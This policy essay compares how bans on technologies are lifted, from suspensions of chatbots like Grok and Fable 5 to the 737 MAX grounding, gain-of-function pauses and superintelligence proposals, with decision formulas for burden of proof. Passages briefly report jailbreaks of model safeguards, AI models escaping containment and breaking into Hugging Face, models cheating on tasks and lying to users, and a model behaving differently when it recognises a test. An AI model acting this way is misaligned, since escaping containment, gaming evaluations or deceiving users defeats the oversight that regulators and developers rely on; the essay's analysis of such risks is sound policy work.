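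Anthropic has since begun drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. With an agreed scale, the two sides could have debated in June how serious the bypass was, not just whether it existed. But the companies drafting the scale benefit if it rarely triggers a ban, so a government would need to set its own thresholds.

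### Police facial recognition in Virginia and New Orleans

Virginia's ban did not set a test that facial recognition had to pass before the ban could be lifted. From July 2021, state law barred local police from buying or using the technology unless another statute expressly authorised it. The legislature passed such a statute in 2022, and it took effect that July. In May 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating, Biometric Update's *Tally of facial recognition bans being overturned keeps growing* described amendments meant to reassure supporters of the ban.

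The 2022 statute lets police use facial recognition software only if the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, has evaluated its algorithm. The algorithm must have achieved at least 98% true positives on a relevant set of images, with minimal differences in performance by race, skin tone, ethnicity or gender. A state purchasing office approves the products, and suppliers must provide new evidence every year. The law also lists permitted uses, forbids live tracking of people in public, and does not let police treat a match as probable cause for a warrant.

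A NIST test is much better evidence than a supplier's assurance, because NIST runs the algorithms itself on images the suppliers have not seen and publishes the results. But a true positive rate covers only searches for people who are in the database. Suppose police run 1,000 searches, and the right person is in the database in 600 of them. Software that exactly meets the 98% standard will find 588 of those people. In the other 400 searches, any name it returns is wrong. If it returns a name in 5% of those searches, police get 20 false leads, or about 3% of all the names returned. If it returns a name in half of them, police get 200 false leads, or about 25%. Software with either result meets the standard, which sets no limit on false matches.

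The requirement of "minimal" differences between groups also has no numerical threshold. This matters because NIST reported in 2019 that some algorithms' false positive rates differed between groups by a factor of 10 to 100. Laboratory tests also do not measure errors by officers, such as choosing a blurred picture or trusting a weak match. Virginia partly addresses this by limiting how police may use a result, so the decision does not have to rest on the accuracy standard alone.

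New Orleans lifted its ban without any such standard. The city council adopted the ban in December 2020 and replaced it in July 2022, after the mayor and the police chief argued that officers needed facial recognition to fight crime. Their evidence was about how the ban might be harming the city, and the council did not make the software's return conditional on its accuracy. The council instead limited its use to a list of serious crimes and relied on trained examiners, whom officers later bypassed by using alerts from private cameras.

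### New York's schools

New York State's moratorium on biometric identification in schools lasted long enough for a study, and the findings were unfavorable to the technology. The state barred schools from buying or using it in December 2020, after a dispute over face-recognition cameras in the Lockport school district. Under the law, the ban could end in July 2022 at the earliest, and only after a study by the state's technology office and a decision by the education commissioner.

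Lawmakers told the office to examine issues including privacy, civil rights, the technology's usefulness for security, and whether it misidentified some groups more often than others. In its August 2023 report, the office concluded that the risks of facial recognition in schools might outweigh the benefits. It pointed to higher rates of false matches for several groups, including children and people of colour. It also doubted the security benefit, because most of the school shooters in the research it cited were current students, and a camera system meant to detect banned outsiders would recognise them as belonging there.

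In September 2023, after the study, the commissioner prohibited facial recognition in schools indefinitely but lifted the moratorium on other biometric tools, such as fingerprint readers. Districts could choose whether to use those tools after considering privacy, effectiveness and parents' views. A later commissioner could reverse the order if better evidence appeared.

New York considered whether the technology would be useful as well as whether it was accurate. A perfect algorithm would meet Virginia's standard but would not stop a pupil who is entitled to be in the building. But New York's study relied on existing research, and the moratorium had ruled out trials in the state's schools that might have produced direct evidence.

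### The cases compared

The table separates what companies promised from what they or others tested. Every column except the last covers evidence that was public when the ban ended or changed. The last column lists later events.

| Case | Time in force | Promises or stated changes | Developer's tests | Independent tests | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy, 2023 | 4 weeks | New notices, objection forms and age declarations | None cited | None of the model; the changes were visible online | Fine of 15 million euros, which OpenAI appealed |
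| DeepSeek, South Korea, 2025 | 72 days (new downloads only) | Revised policy, end to the transfer of users' text | None cited | The commission's investigation of data transfers | Commission's recommendations still to carry out |
| Grok, Philippines, 2026 | 5 days | End to manipulation of content, local version | None published | Officials cited a check but gave no results | Reuters obtained 29 images from 43 prompts a week later, outside the region |
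| Grok, Malaysia, 2026 | 12 days | X's confirmation that safeguards were in place | None published | None published | The same Reuters test, four days later |
| Grok, Indonesia, 2026 | About 3 weeks | Written plan from X | None published | None by the government; Reuters had tested Grok elsewhere | Verification due after access returned; US lawsuits in November |
| Fable 5, United States, 2026 | 18 days | Monitoring, reporting and cooperation | Over 99% of attempts with one technique blocked | By CAISI, known through Anthropic's account | More false alarms; controls can return |
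| Mythos 5, United States, 2026 | 14 days for some US organisations | As for Fable 5 | Comparisons with weaker models, made on Fable 5 | No separate result published | Access still limited to approved organisations after 30 June |
| Police facial recognition, Virginia | 1 year | Statutory limits on use | Not sufficient under the law | NIST accuracy tests, required for each algorithm | Suppliers must renew the evidence every year |
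| Police facial recognition, New Orleans | About 19 months | Limits on use and review by examiners | None required | None required | Police used private alerts outside the review |
| Facial recognition in New York schools | Since December 2020 | None accepted as sufficient | None required | State study of existing research | Ban made indefinite in 2023; other biometric tools left to districts |

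## How have other fields lifted a moratorium on a risky technology?

Moratoriums in other fields have often lasted longer than the bans on AI products and produced more evidence before they ended. Four moratoriums, on gene-splicing experiments, research that makes viruses more dangerous, silicone breast implants and the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, lasted between seven months and 14 years. These four were not sampled but are included because they are famous, so they cannot show how often moratoriums end well.

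### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms, often so that bacteria will copy it. In July 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences published a letter asking researchers to pause certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The committee's members feared that a harmless bacterium might acquire genes for a toxin or a tumour virus and then spread. The pause was voluntary, and nobody could punish a scientist who ignored it.

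In February 1975 researchers from many countries met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most of the work on recombinant DNA should resume, although they had not shown that it was safe. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) says that evaluating the hazards had proved extremely difficult. The conference instead matched the strictness of containment to the estimated risk of each kind of experiment, on a four-level scale.

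At the lowest level, for bacteria that already exchange genes in nature, scientists had to do little more than wear laboratory coats, avoid eating at the bench and disinfect promptly. At the highest, they needed air locks, exit showers and treatment of exhaust air. Some experiments remained off limits, including those using DNA from highly dangerous microbes or toxin genes.

Researchers could also contain experiments biologically, by using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. The conference expected this to make experiments safer by many orders of magnitude. Researchers had to test the bacteria rigorously before relying on them. They could therefore test whether the host bacteria survived outside the laboratory instead of having to determine how dangerous an unknown organism would be, which nobody could do.

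The statement also described how restrictions could loosen. Random pieces of DNA from warm-blooded animals might contain unknown viruses, so scientists copying them had to use moderate containment and weakened bacteria. Once they had worked out what was in a piece, they could handle it under lighter rules. Berg and colleagues called all the risk levels interim and expected them to rise or fall with experience.

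The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, issued guidelines in 1976. The encyclopedia article *Asilomar Conference* describes the conference's recommendations as the model for these guidelines. The NIH relaxed them in steps from the late 1970s, as experiments went ahead without the feared accidents and tests of the hazards gave reassuring results. The scientists who wrote the original terms stood to gain from resuming work, which is a reason to be careful about copying the process, even though their estimates turned out to err on the side of safety.

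### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2026

Gain-of-function research gives an organism new or stronger properties. The controversial kind makes a virus deadlier or easier to catch, to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for experiments likely to do this to influenza, SARS or MERS viruses. The pause did not forbid privately funded work, and the NIH later exempted some of the projects it had stopped.

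The NIH commissioned a consultancy, Gryphon Scientific, to assess the risks and benefits. Its report, completed in 2016, found that only a small part of the research carried a substantially higher risk. But records of human error in high-security laboratories were scarce, so Gryphon was more confident about how the risk of a modified virus compared with that of a natural one than about the size of either risk.

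Critics replied that a relative risk was not enough to judge whether the research was acceptable. Suppose a modified strain is ten times as likely as a natural one to escape and start a pandemic. If the natural strain's yearly chance of doing so is one in a million, the modified strain's is one in 100,000, which some people might accept in return for a better vaccine. But if the natural strain's chance is one in 10,000, the modified strain's is one in 1,000, which few would accept. Scientists on the two sides had already published absolute estimates that differed by many orders of magnitude. The benefits were also hard to quantify, partly because safer research might have produced some of them.

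The assessment did help officials decide which experiments needed closer attention. In December 2017 the NIH lifted the pause, although the dispute about the size of the risk was still unresolved. A federal panel began to review the riskiest proposals one by one before they received money.

This arrangement did not last. A broader policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. The day before, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace the policy within 120 days and told agencies to end funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The office missed that deadline (Reason, 2025), and the replacement arrived more than ten months late.

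On 20 July, the United States Government (2026) issued a new policy that prohibits federal funding for research with a substantial risk of making a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways, if the consequences for society could be serious. If research only might have this effect, an independent body must review the project to make sure it stays outside the prohibition. The suspension of these uncertain cases, in force since 2025, continues until agencies have published their guidance, due by mid-January 2027, and the review process exists.

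Researchers first classify their own proposals. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that a project is harmless, and a researcher or institution that makes a false declaration can lose five years of funding. The government must review the policy at least every four years, but the policy does not specify what finding would end the prohibition. According to the policy, stopping privately funded research would take new legislation. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) warn that the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks, as did opponents of the 2014 pause.

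### Silicone breast implants, 1992–2006

Silicone breast implants were already on sale when the United States began to regulate medical devices closely in 1976, so manufacturers had never had to prove them safe. In 1991 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) told manufacturers to submit evidence. It then asked them to stop selling the implants while it reviewed the evidence, and concluded in 1992 that none had supplied enough data, according to the FDA's *Silicone Gel-Filled Breast Implant Timeline*. The main fears were that leaking silicone caused cancer or connective tissue disease, in which the immune system may attack joints and skin.

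The FDA still allowed women to receive silicone implants by joining a study if they needed reconstruction, for example after cancer surgery, or had to replace an existing implant, but not if they wanted larger breasts for cosmetic reasons. The distinction reflected need, since the silicone was the same in both groups.

Allowing silicone breast implants within studies did not quickly produce the evidence needed for approval. The FDA did not authorise the main clinical studies until 1998 for the company now called Allergan and 2000 for its competitor Mentor. In April 2005 the agency's outside advisers voted seven to two in favour of Mentor's implants and five to four against Allergan's. The FDA approved both in November 2006. According to CancerNetwork's *FDA approves two silicone gel filled breast implants*, the agency cited trials that had followed women for up to four years and said it now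 understood which complications occurred and how often.

Four years is short for a device that many women keep for more than a decade, so the FDA required six further studies from each company. In the largest, each company enrolled more than 40,000 women and was supposed to follow them for ten years. The FDA's *Update on the Safety of Silicone Gel-Filled Breast Implants (2011)* shows that follow-up had gone poorly by then.

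| Study | Women enrolled | Follow-up reported in 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Allergan, main clinical study | 715 | 66% at ten years |
| Mentor, main clinical study | 1,008 | 58% at eight years |
| Allergan, large study | More than 40,000 | 60% at two years |
| Mentor, large study | More than 40,000 | 21% at three years |

Mentor's large study therefore had three-year data on roughly 8,400 women. If a complication affects one woman in 10,000 within three years, the chance of finding no cases is about 2% among 40,000 women but 43% among 8,400, assuming the missing women were no more likely than the others to fall ill. Diana Zuckerman, who headed a research group on medical safety, called some of the results "unusable" in the Los Angeles Times' *FDA stands by silicone breast implants*.

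The agency still found no apparent link to connective tissue disease or breast cancer. It judged that women could make an informed choice, even though up to one in five women with a first cosmetic implant, and one in two with a first reconstruction, needed the device removed within ten years. The one new danger it reported, a rare lymphoma, was found through reports of individual cases. Required monitoring is therefore much less useful if nobody makes sure that participants stay in the study, and a separate channel for reporting harm can reveal harms that a large study misses.

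### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2019–2020

Two crashes of the 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a wrong reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, the European Union the next day and the United States the day after.

Within days of banning the 737 MAX, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) announced its conditions for lifting the ban, according to AirlineRatings' *European safety agency gives green light to 737 MAX*. They included a sufficient understanding of both accidents, approval of Boeing's design changes, and an independent review of the wider design. Boeing therefore knew early what it had to show, which most developers of banned AI products have not.

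In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which had originally certified the Boeing 737 MAX, decided when to lift its grounding. The FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) records that investigators identified seven safety issues behind the accidents. Boeing redesigned the software to use both flight computers at once. The FAA tested how the new software responded to failures, audited how Boeing had written it, had airline crews try it and flew the modified aircraft. Experts from NASA, the air force and elsewhere who had not worked on the original certification also reviewed the changes.

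The FAA lifted the grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX on 18 November 2020, after 20 months. According to the FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Reading Room*, airlines had to install the new software and a warning for when the two sensors disagreed, reroute some wiring and adopt new procedures. They also had to train their pilots, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service.

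EASA made its own decision in January 2021, and its review found problems beyond MCAS. According to EASA's *Boeing 737 MAX Return to Service Report* (2021), damage to one bundle of wires could also have moved the tail surface that controls the nose. The results of some simulated failures differed from those in Boeing's documents. Boeing had also not suitably tested how sensor failures would affect certain high-precision approaches to airports. EASA's own simulations were inconclusive, so it let the aircraft fly but prohibited those approaches. China did not clear the aircraft until December 2021, according to Luo's *China to allow 737 MAX to fly* (2021).

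Work on the original problem continues. EASA got Boeing to agree in 2021 to improve the sensor system further, and existing jets must have such improvements by October 2029, according to AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*. The FAA itself inspected every new 737 MAX before delivery, and began sharing that task with Boeing again only in September 2025, according to The Independent's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight*. These measures did not prevent a panel from blowing off a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024. That accident involved a manufacturing problem, so it is not evidence that the repair of MCAS failed, but it shows that a thorough review of one danger gives little assurance about others.

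### Who had to prove what

| Case | Who had to supply the evidence | What stayed allowed | Who checked it | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | The scientists who had called the pause | Research outside the listed experiments | Other scientists, then the NIH | Rules that the NIH relaxed with experience |
| Gain-of-function research, 2014–2017 | The government, then each applicant for funding | Exempted projects and private research | A consultancy and federal advisers | Case-by-case review, then a funding ban |
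| Silicone implants | Manufacturers | Reconstruction and replacement, within studies | The FDA and its outside advisers | Large studies with many women missing |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing | Test flights, no passenger service | Several national regulators and outside experts | Inspection of each new jet, further changes by 2029 |

Placing the burden of proof on a company gives it a reason to pay for evidence, and that reason is stronger the less the company can sell in the meantime. Boeing could not deliver any 737 MAX to an American airline until the FAA was satisfied. Implant makers kept part of their market during the moratorium, which may help explain why their main studies started so late. But continued use spared many cancer patients a long wait, so a regulator that wants both access and evidence could set a deadline for the studies.

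Separate decisions by several regulators are valuable only if each regulator examines different evidence. EASA ran its own simulations and restricted landing approaches that its tests did not support. Malaysia, the Philippines and Indonesia also decided separately to readmit Grok, but all three relied heavily on assurances from the same group of companies, so their agreement adds little evidence.

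### How far the comparison holds for AI

Regulators could let the 737 MAX fly again partly because they knew what had gone wrong and could reproduce it in a simulator. Some AI suspensions concerned equally definite faults, such as DeepSeek's transfers of Korean users' text. But Fable 5 was banned for fear of jailbreaks that nobody had yet found and so nobody could reproduce.

An aircraft stays the same after approval unless someone changes it, and the regulator can require approval for the change. An AI company can alter a model or its filters overnight, and even an unchanged model may give different answers to the same request. Evidence about an AI product therefore goes out of date faster. Ten years of follow-up, which the FDA wanted for implants, would be of limited use for a model that its developer replaces within months.

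Software is in some ways easier to test, monitor and withdraw than aircraft or medical implants. A tester can put thousands of requests to a chatbot for less than the price of one test flight, and a provider can log what its system does without asking users to return for an examination. If the system proves dangerous, the provider can switch it off for everyone at once, whereas removing an implant takes surgery. None of this helps once a developer has published a model's weights, because people can then run copies that nobody monitors.

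The Asilomar approach depends on effective containment. Weakened bacteria die outside the laboratory, but in 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic reached external computer systems from environments meant to contain them. Estimating the hazard in advance is also harder for AI. Biologists could assign an experiment to a containment level based on the source of the DNA, and a toxin gene does not grow more dangerous each year. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computing used in training, which becomes a worse guide as algorithms improve.

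A halt to frontier AI would most resemble the pause on gain-of-function research. Both concern a catastrophe that has not happened in the form people fear and would harm people who never agreed to the risk, and experts disagree enormously about how probable it is. More than a decade of argument and an expensive assessment have not produced a stable policy on virus research. Politics and the dispute over the origin of Covid-19 also shaped that history, so a halt to AI need not follow the same course, but a commissioned study is unlikely to settle when to lift it.

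The 2026 policy generally does not prohibit purely computational biology, including the use of software to design new organisms. A researcher could therefore lawfully design an organism on a computer even if no federal grant would pay to build it. The policy also sets up a group of agencies to monitor how AI is changing the life sciences.

An AI model may recognise a test and behave differently because of it, a difficulty that none of the four earlier cases had. Aircraft and bacteria, for example, do not change their behaviour because a regulator is inspecting them. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence when the model can recognise the test, as OpenAI's Astra often did.

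## What should have to be shown before a ban is lifted?

A government can set many conditions for lifting a ban, from the repair of one fault to public consent. The table sorts these conditions into seven kinds. Two of its examples are the Boeing 737 MAX and Virginia's law on police facial recognition, and the rest come from proposals about advanced AI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, released a statement on superintelligence, which Hardin (2026) reproduces in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, later defended it in a debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, transcribed in Shapira's *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues lists conditions for ending a worldwide halt, and Metzinger (2021), in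 *Artificial Suffering*, proposes a moratorium on research that might make machines conscious.

| Kind of criterion | Example | Merit | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named defect repaired | EASA wanted approved design changes and an understanding of both 737 MAX crashes | The developer knows what to fix | Other defects remain |
| Numerical standard | Virginia demands at least 98% true positives | Leaves little to argue about | The number may miss what matters, such as false matches |
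| Accepted safety case | Tegmark: "the company's obligation to demonstrate that they meet the standards" | The developer can choose how to prove its point | Assessors may lack independence or knowledge |
| Track record | Scher and colleagues: "years-long track record of successfully solving alignment-related problems" | Rests on results, not forecasts | Future problems may be harder |
| Expert consensus | Superintelligence statement: "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" | Draws on evidence that no single test covers | People disagree about who is an expert |
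| Public consent | Superintelligence statement: "strong public buy-in" | Those who bear the risk have a say | Popularity is not evidence of safety |
| Expiry date | Metzinger: "Until 2050" | Everybody knows when the ban ends | The danger may outlast the date |

### Numbers and safety cases

A numerical standard works best where somebody can count failures. Tegmark's model is nuclear power. He says a company must calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years before it may start building. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) examines a similar idea for AI from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Outside assessors would cap the existential risk from each frontier company at, for example, 1% a month.

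That limit is far looser than it looks. A risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% a year, more than 1,000 times Tegmark's figure for a reactor, and three companies at the limit would together create a yearly risk of about 30%. The limit would also be much harder to check than one for a reactor. Engineers can estimate the risk of a meltdown partly from how often pumps and valves fail, but nobody has such records for losing control of an AI system. If one assessor put a model's monthly risk at 0.1% and another at 5%, neither could easily prove the other wrong.

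A standard may also be impossible to meet in the time available. In Gan's main example, developers working at full speed take 18 months to reach AI that outperforms top experts, and a regulator can delay them by at most 12 months before a rival catches up. Without further safety research, the final model's risk would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers have to halve the risk almost six times. If a company devotes all its computing to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and all of them together take about 17 of the 30 months available. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as assumed, no policy could meet both the ceiling and the deadline. Nobody has measured that productivity, and Gan's inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgements, so the example illustrates the conflict but does not predict when it will occur.

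A safety case leaves the developer to decide how to show that its system is safe enough. Ball objects that aviation regulators check positive claims about parts, such as whether the metal in a turbine meets a standard, rather than making a company prove that its aircraft will never crash. He doubts that anyone can list such claims for a system that can do almost anything. He also fears that a regulator with power over all AI would come under pressure to require, for example, that a model cause no job losses. Tegmark replies that governments need only name the harms they will not accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons, and let companies find ways to rule them out. Both want claims that somebody can check, but they disagree about whether anyone can yet turn "under control" into such a claim.

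### The superintelligence statement

The October 2025 statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is scientific consensus and public support. More than 32,000 people had signed it when thezvi published the commentary *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The statement does not define who counts as an expert, or what counts as consensus or public support.

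The answer can depend heavily on which experts are asked. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports an older survey that asked how likely machines were to greatly surpass people in most professions within 30 years of reaching human level. The median answer was 90% among people from conferences on artificial general intelligence, but 50% among the most-cited AI researchers. A panel on safety could divide in the same way. Researchers at AI companies know the systems best but may profit from a favourable verdict, while people who chose to work on AI risk were probably worried about it beforehand.

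The share of experts that counts as consensus matters just as much. In the 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 62% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome below 10%. If "safely" meant a risk below 10% and "consensus" meant a simple majority, AI researchers would have met the condition two years before the statement was written. If consensus meant 90% of researchers, they would have fallen well short. The words "will be done" make the condition harder to assess, because experts would have to judge both whether a safe method exists and how carefully a particular developer would work.

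Polls give a rough idea of public consent. In the institute's own poll, 64% of Americans thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) says a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated the 64% figure. Tegmark's claim that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence has much weaker support, because it counts everyone outside the 5% as an opponent, including people with no opinion.

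None of these figures measures buy-in. The 64% who support waiting for the scientists might or might not consent once the scientists agreed. A government would need to ask people directly whether they accept a particular project with a stated risk, and decide beforehand what share is enough, such as 51% or 75%. It would also have to decide whether Americans can consent on behalf of everyone else who would bear the risk.

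Critics say these conditions amount to a permanent ban. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, argues that nobody can cleanly meet either condition, so the ban could end only if people relaxed them. A reader of thezvi's post asks whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, has ever met the conditions. The recombinant DNA researchers at Asilomar came close to meeting the first one in 1975, but they did not make public consent a condition.

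Ball's objection is more practical. He thinks researchers must build at least large parts of a superintelligence to find out whether it is safe. If only an approved group may do so, that group has a monopoly on a very powerful technology, which he also considers dangerous. According to thezvi, Ball said he would have stayed silent if the statement had opposed superintelligence for ever, because his concern is the idea of "until proven safe". Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, was surprised, since he had assumed the conditions were there to win over people like Ball.

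The defenders answer that the statement is a call for ordinary caution. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher who signed it, says in Hardin's press release that it is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. thezvi, who also signed, does not think anyone can prove a superintelligence safe, and wants the risk reduced to an acceptable level instead. Tegmark points out that people rightly called for an end to child labour before they had defined "child" or "labour". But the signatories do not all read the statement the same way. Another, writing in Asia Times, describes it as an unequivocal call for a "global ban" and contrasts it with the temporary pause proposed in 2023.

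The defenders make a good case that a statement of principle can leave out the details, but a law needs them. Without them, a government that wanted to keep the ban could always call the consensus too narrow, and one that wanted to end it could pick a friendly panel. The scope is also unsettled, because the statement defines superintelligence as AI that significantly outperforms all humans at "essentially all" cognitive tasks, while the press release says "most". Ball expects that by about 2030 there will be a system that solves the great open problems of mathematics and is better than anyone at coding and legal reasoning, without threatening humanity. Such a system might fall under the press release's definition but not the statement's.

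### The draft treaty's conditions

Scher and colleagues suggest more specific conditions for ending their proposed halt. These include the track record in the table, a consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence are effective, strong controls on misuse and proliferation, and a cautious development project under global monitoring. World leaders might also require progress on problems such as unemployment and concentrated power. Scher and colleagues leave the exact details open to debate.

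These conditions improve on the October statement because they identify what experts must agree on and who would do the building. The track record could also be measured. Scher and colleagues cite working jailbreaks and models that cheat on tasks and lie to users as evidence that alignment remains unsolved, and inspectors could count such failures each year. But the record would cover only models weak enough for the treaty to allow. Scher and colleagues expect much harder problems to appear only in systems so capable that humanity could not recover from a failure, so by their own argument even a perfect record would be incomplete evidence.

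Ball's objection about monopoly also applies to the monitored project. Even if countries agreed on alignment methods, they would still need to agree on who controls the project and who can stop it.

### Metzinger's moratorium to 2050

The philosopher Metzinger is concerned with harm to machines themselves. He wants a global ban until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or indirectly and knowingly risks" creating artificial consciousness. Conscious machines might suffer, and developers might copy them in enormous numbers. He considers it unethical to risk suffering on that scale when nobody has a theory of consciousness good enough to estimate the risk.

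The date is only a default. Metzinger wants research on artificial suffering to refine the moratorium over time, and he accepts that the findings could end it early or extend it beyond 2050. He does not specify which findings would do so, but his analysis of suffering suggests a possible test. In his account, a system can suffer only if it meets four conditions:

1. It is conscious.
2. It has a conscious model of itself.
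3. That model can include bad states that the system wants to end.
4. The system experiences those states as simply real, and cannot distance itself from them by recognising them as its own representations.

On this account, a developer could show that a system cannot suffer by showing that its design fails at least one of these conditions.

Nobody can yet apply that test with confidence. Metzinger calls the four conditions a first working concept, and no accepted measurement shows whether a machine is conscious. Nobody knows what unit of suffering to count either, which he calls the "metric problem". He tentatively proposes counting single moments in which a system experiences a bad state as its own. He also warns that the research needed to settle the matter might create the first artificial suffering, much as Ball thinks that research on superintelligence requires building some of it.

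*Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that Metzinger's case rests on a category error and is unsound as formulated. Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues (2024), in *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions*, largely agree with Metzinger and recommend that nobody intentionally build conscious AI until its promises and dangers are clearer. They think the worst outcome would be a society that wrongly believed its conscious machines felt nothing, and the second worst would be one that wrongly believed its unconscious machines were conscious. If the public could be wrong in either direction, its consent would be poor evidence that lifting the moratorium was safe.

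### The burden of proof

The burden of proof determines whether a ban continues when the evidence is inconclusive. A ban that lasts until somebody shows that the technology is safe would stay in force, while a ban with an expiry date would end unless its supporters won a new decision. This is a problem for Metzinger's proposed ban, which would expire in 2050. Scientists may know as little about machine consciousness then as they do now, in which case his argument would favour extending the ban, but it would end by default.

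In the debate Shapira hosted, Tegmark puts the burden of proof on developers, as drug regulators do. Ball prefers to let companies release products, with courts awarding damages for any harm and standards written once people have experience with the technology. He concedes that damages work badly for disasters too costly for any company to pay for. Tegmark accepts Ball's approach for most technology, including most AI, but thinks it fails when even one mistake would be unacceptable.

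How strong the proof must be depends on the cost of each possible mistake. Let D be the cost of keeping a ban on something that was safe, and F the cost of lifting a ban on something that then does serious harm. Let p be the probability of that harm if the government lifts the ban. Lifting costs pF on average, and keeping the ban costs (1 − p)D. Lifting is therefore better when pF < (1 − p)D, which rearranges to

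p < D / (D + F).

Suppose F is the loss from lifting the ban on a harmful system, and D is the loss from keeping it on a safe one. The government should lift the ban once the probability that the system is harmful falls below D / (D + F). If the two mistakes are equally bad, this limit is 50%. If F is nine times D, it is 10%, and if F is 99 times D, it is 1%. A lower limit requires stronger evidence of safety.

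Under the earlier assumptions about a two-year delay to advanced AI, D is 20 million lives and F is 8 billion, so the highest acceptable risk is about 0.25%. That figure depends heavily on what D includes. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, points out that superhuman AI might prevent other catastrophes, such as those from synthetic biology, so delaying it could raise the total risk. If the two-year delay added 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction from such causes, D would rise by 8 million lives and the acceptable risk would rise to 0.35%. A government may also count only its own country's losses and include defeat in a technological race in D, and so accept a higher risk than the rest of the world would.

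### Irreversible harm

F, the harm from wrongly lifting a ban, is small when a government can quickly undo its mistake. Suppose that a restored image generator would do 10 units of harm a month, and that wrongly keeping it banned would do 20 units of harm in total. If officials would notice the harm and block the tool again within two months, F is 20 and the acceptable risk is 20 / 40, or 50%. If the developer has published the model's weights, nobody can recall the copies. Ten years of harm would make F 1,200 units, and the acceptable risk would fall to 20 / 1,220, or 1.6%.

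Relying on a company's promises, as Indonesia did with Grok, is therefore easier to defend for an online service than for a model that anyone can download. It would be hardest to defend for a superintelligence that might escape control, because no government could reimpose the ban if it did.

### The value of waiting

The rule so far leaves out a government's option to keep the ban for another year and learn more. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) summarises the standard result in economics that a firm should generally demand more than a positive expected profit before making an irreversible investment with an uncertain return, because being able to wait is valuable. Lifting a ban is a similar decision if the harm would be irreversible.

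Suppose that a year's wait wastes a share k of D if the technology is safe, and that a study during that year has a probability r of exposing the danger if there is one. The study never raises a false alarm, and the government lifts the ban if it finds nothing. Waiting then costs, on average, (1 − p)kD in lost benefits plus p(1 − r)F from dangers that the study misses. Lifting at once is better than waiting only when

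p < kD / (kD + rF).

If F = 99D, waiting for the study wastes a tenth of the benefit, and the study finds half of all dangers, then the highest acceptable risk for lifting the ban immediately falls from 1% to 0.2%. A government that estimates the risk at 0.5% should therefore wait, although the simple rule would let it lift the ban now.

Waiting for a study makes the rule stricter only if the chance of finding the danger (r) is greater than the share of the benefit lost by waiting (k). A study with a 5% chance of finding the danger would not justify losing a tenth of the benefit. Each further year of waiting loses more of the benefit, and a government that never decides which result would satisfy it can keep commissioning studies indefinitely. Waiting also carries some risk. In Gan's model, existing systems stay dangerous during a pause, so waiting helps only if safety research reduces the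 risk enough to make up for this.

The main dispute is over how large r is when nobody may build stronger systems. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models a society that learns both by waiting and by developing a technology further. Holding back now preserves the option to stop later, but it gives up what developers would have discovered. The paper argues that the 2023 call for a pause now seems premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. It appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Even without that incident, a good outcome would not prove that continuing was the right decision in 2023, because an unwise decision can still turn out well.

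A regulator can learn more by allowing limited use than by keeping a complete ban, and at less risk than lifting the ban entirely. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* notes that a pilot is valuable only if it can change the later decision, and that proceeding in steps preserves a real choice only if the possible loss is limited and somebody has a credible right to stop. A trial that a government would find politically impossible to end is therefore close to lifting the ban entirely.

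### Bans that leak

A ban that does not prevent the harm is less worth keeping. Let u be the probability that a real danger causes the same harm even with the ban in force, for example because a foreign developer builds the system. Keeping the ban then costs (1 − p)D + puF, and lifting is better when

p < D / (D + (1 − u)F).

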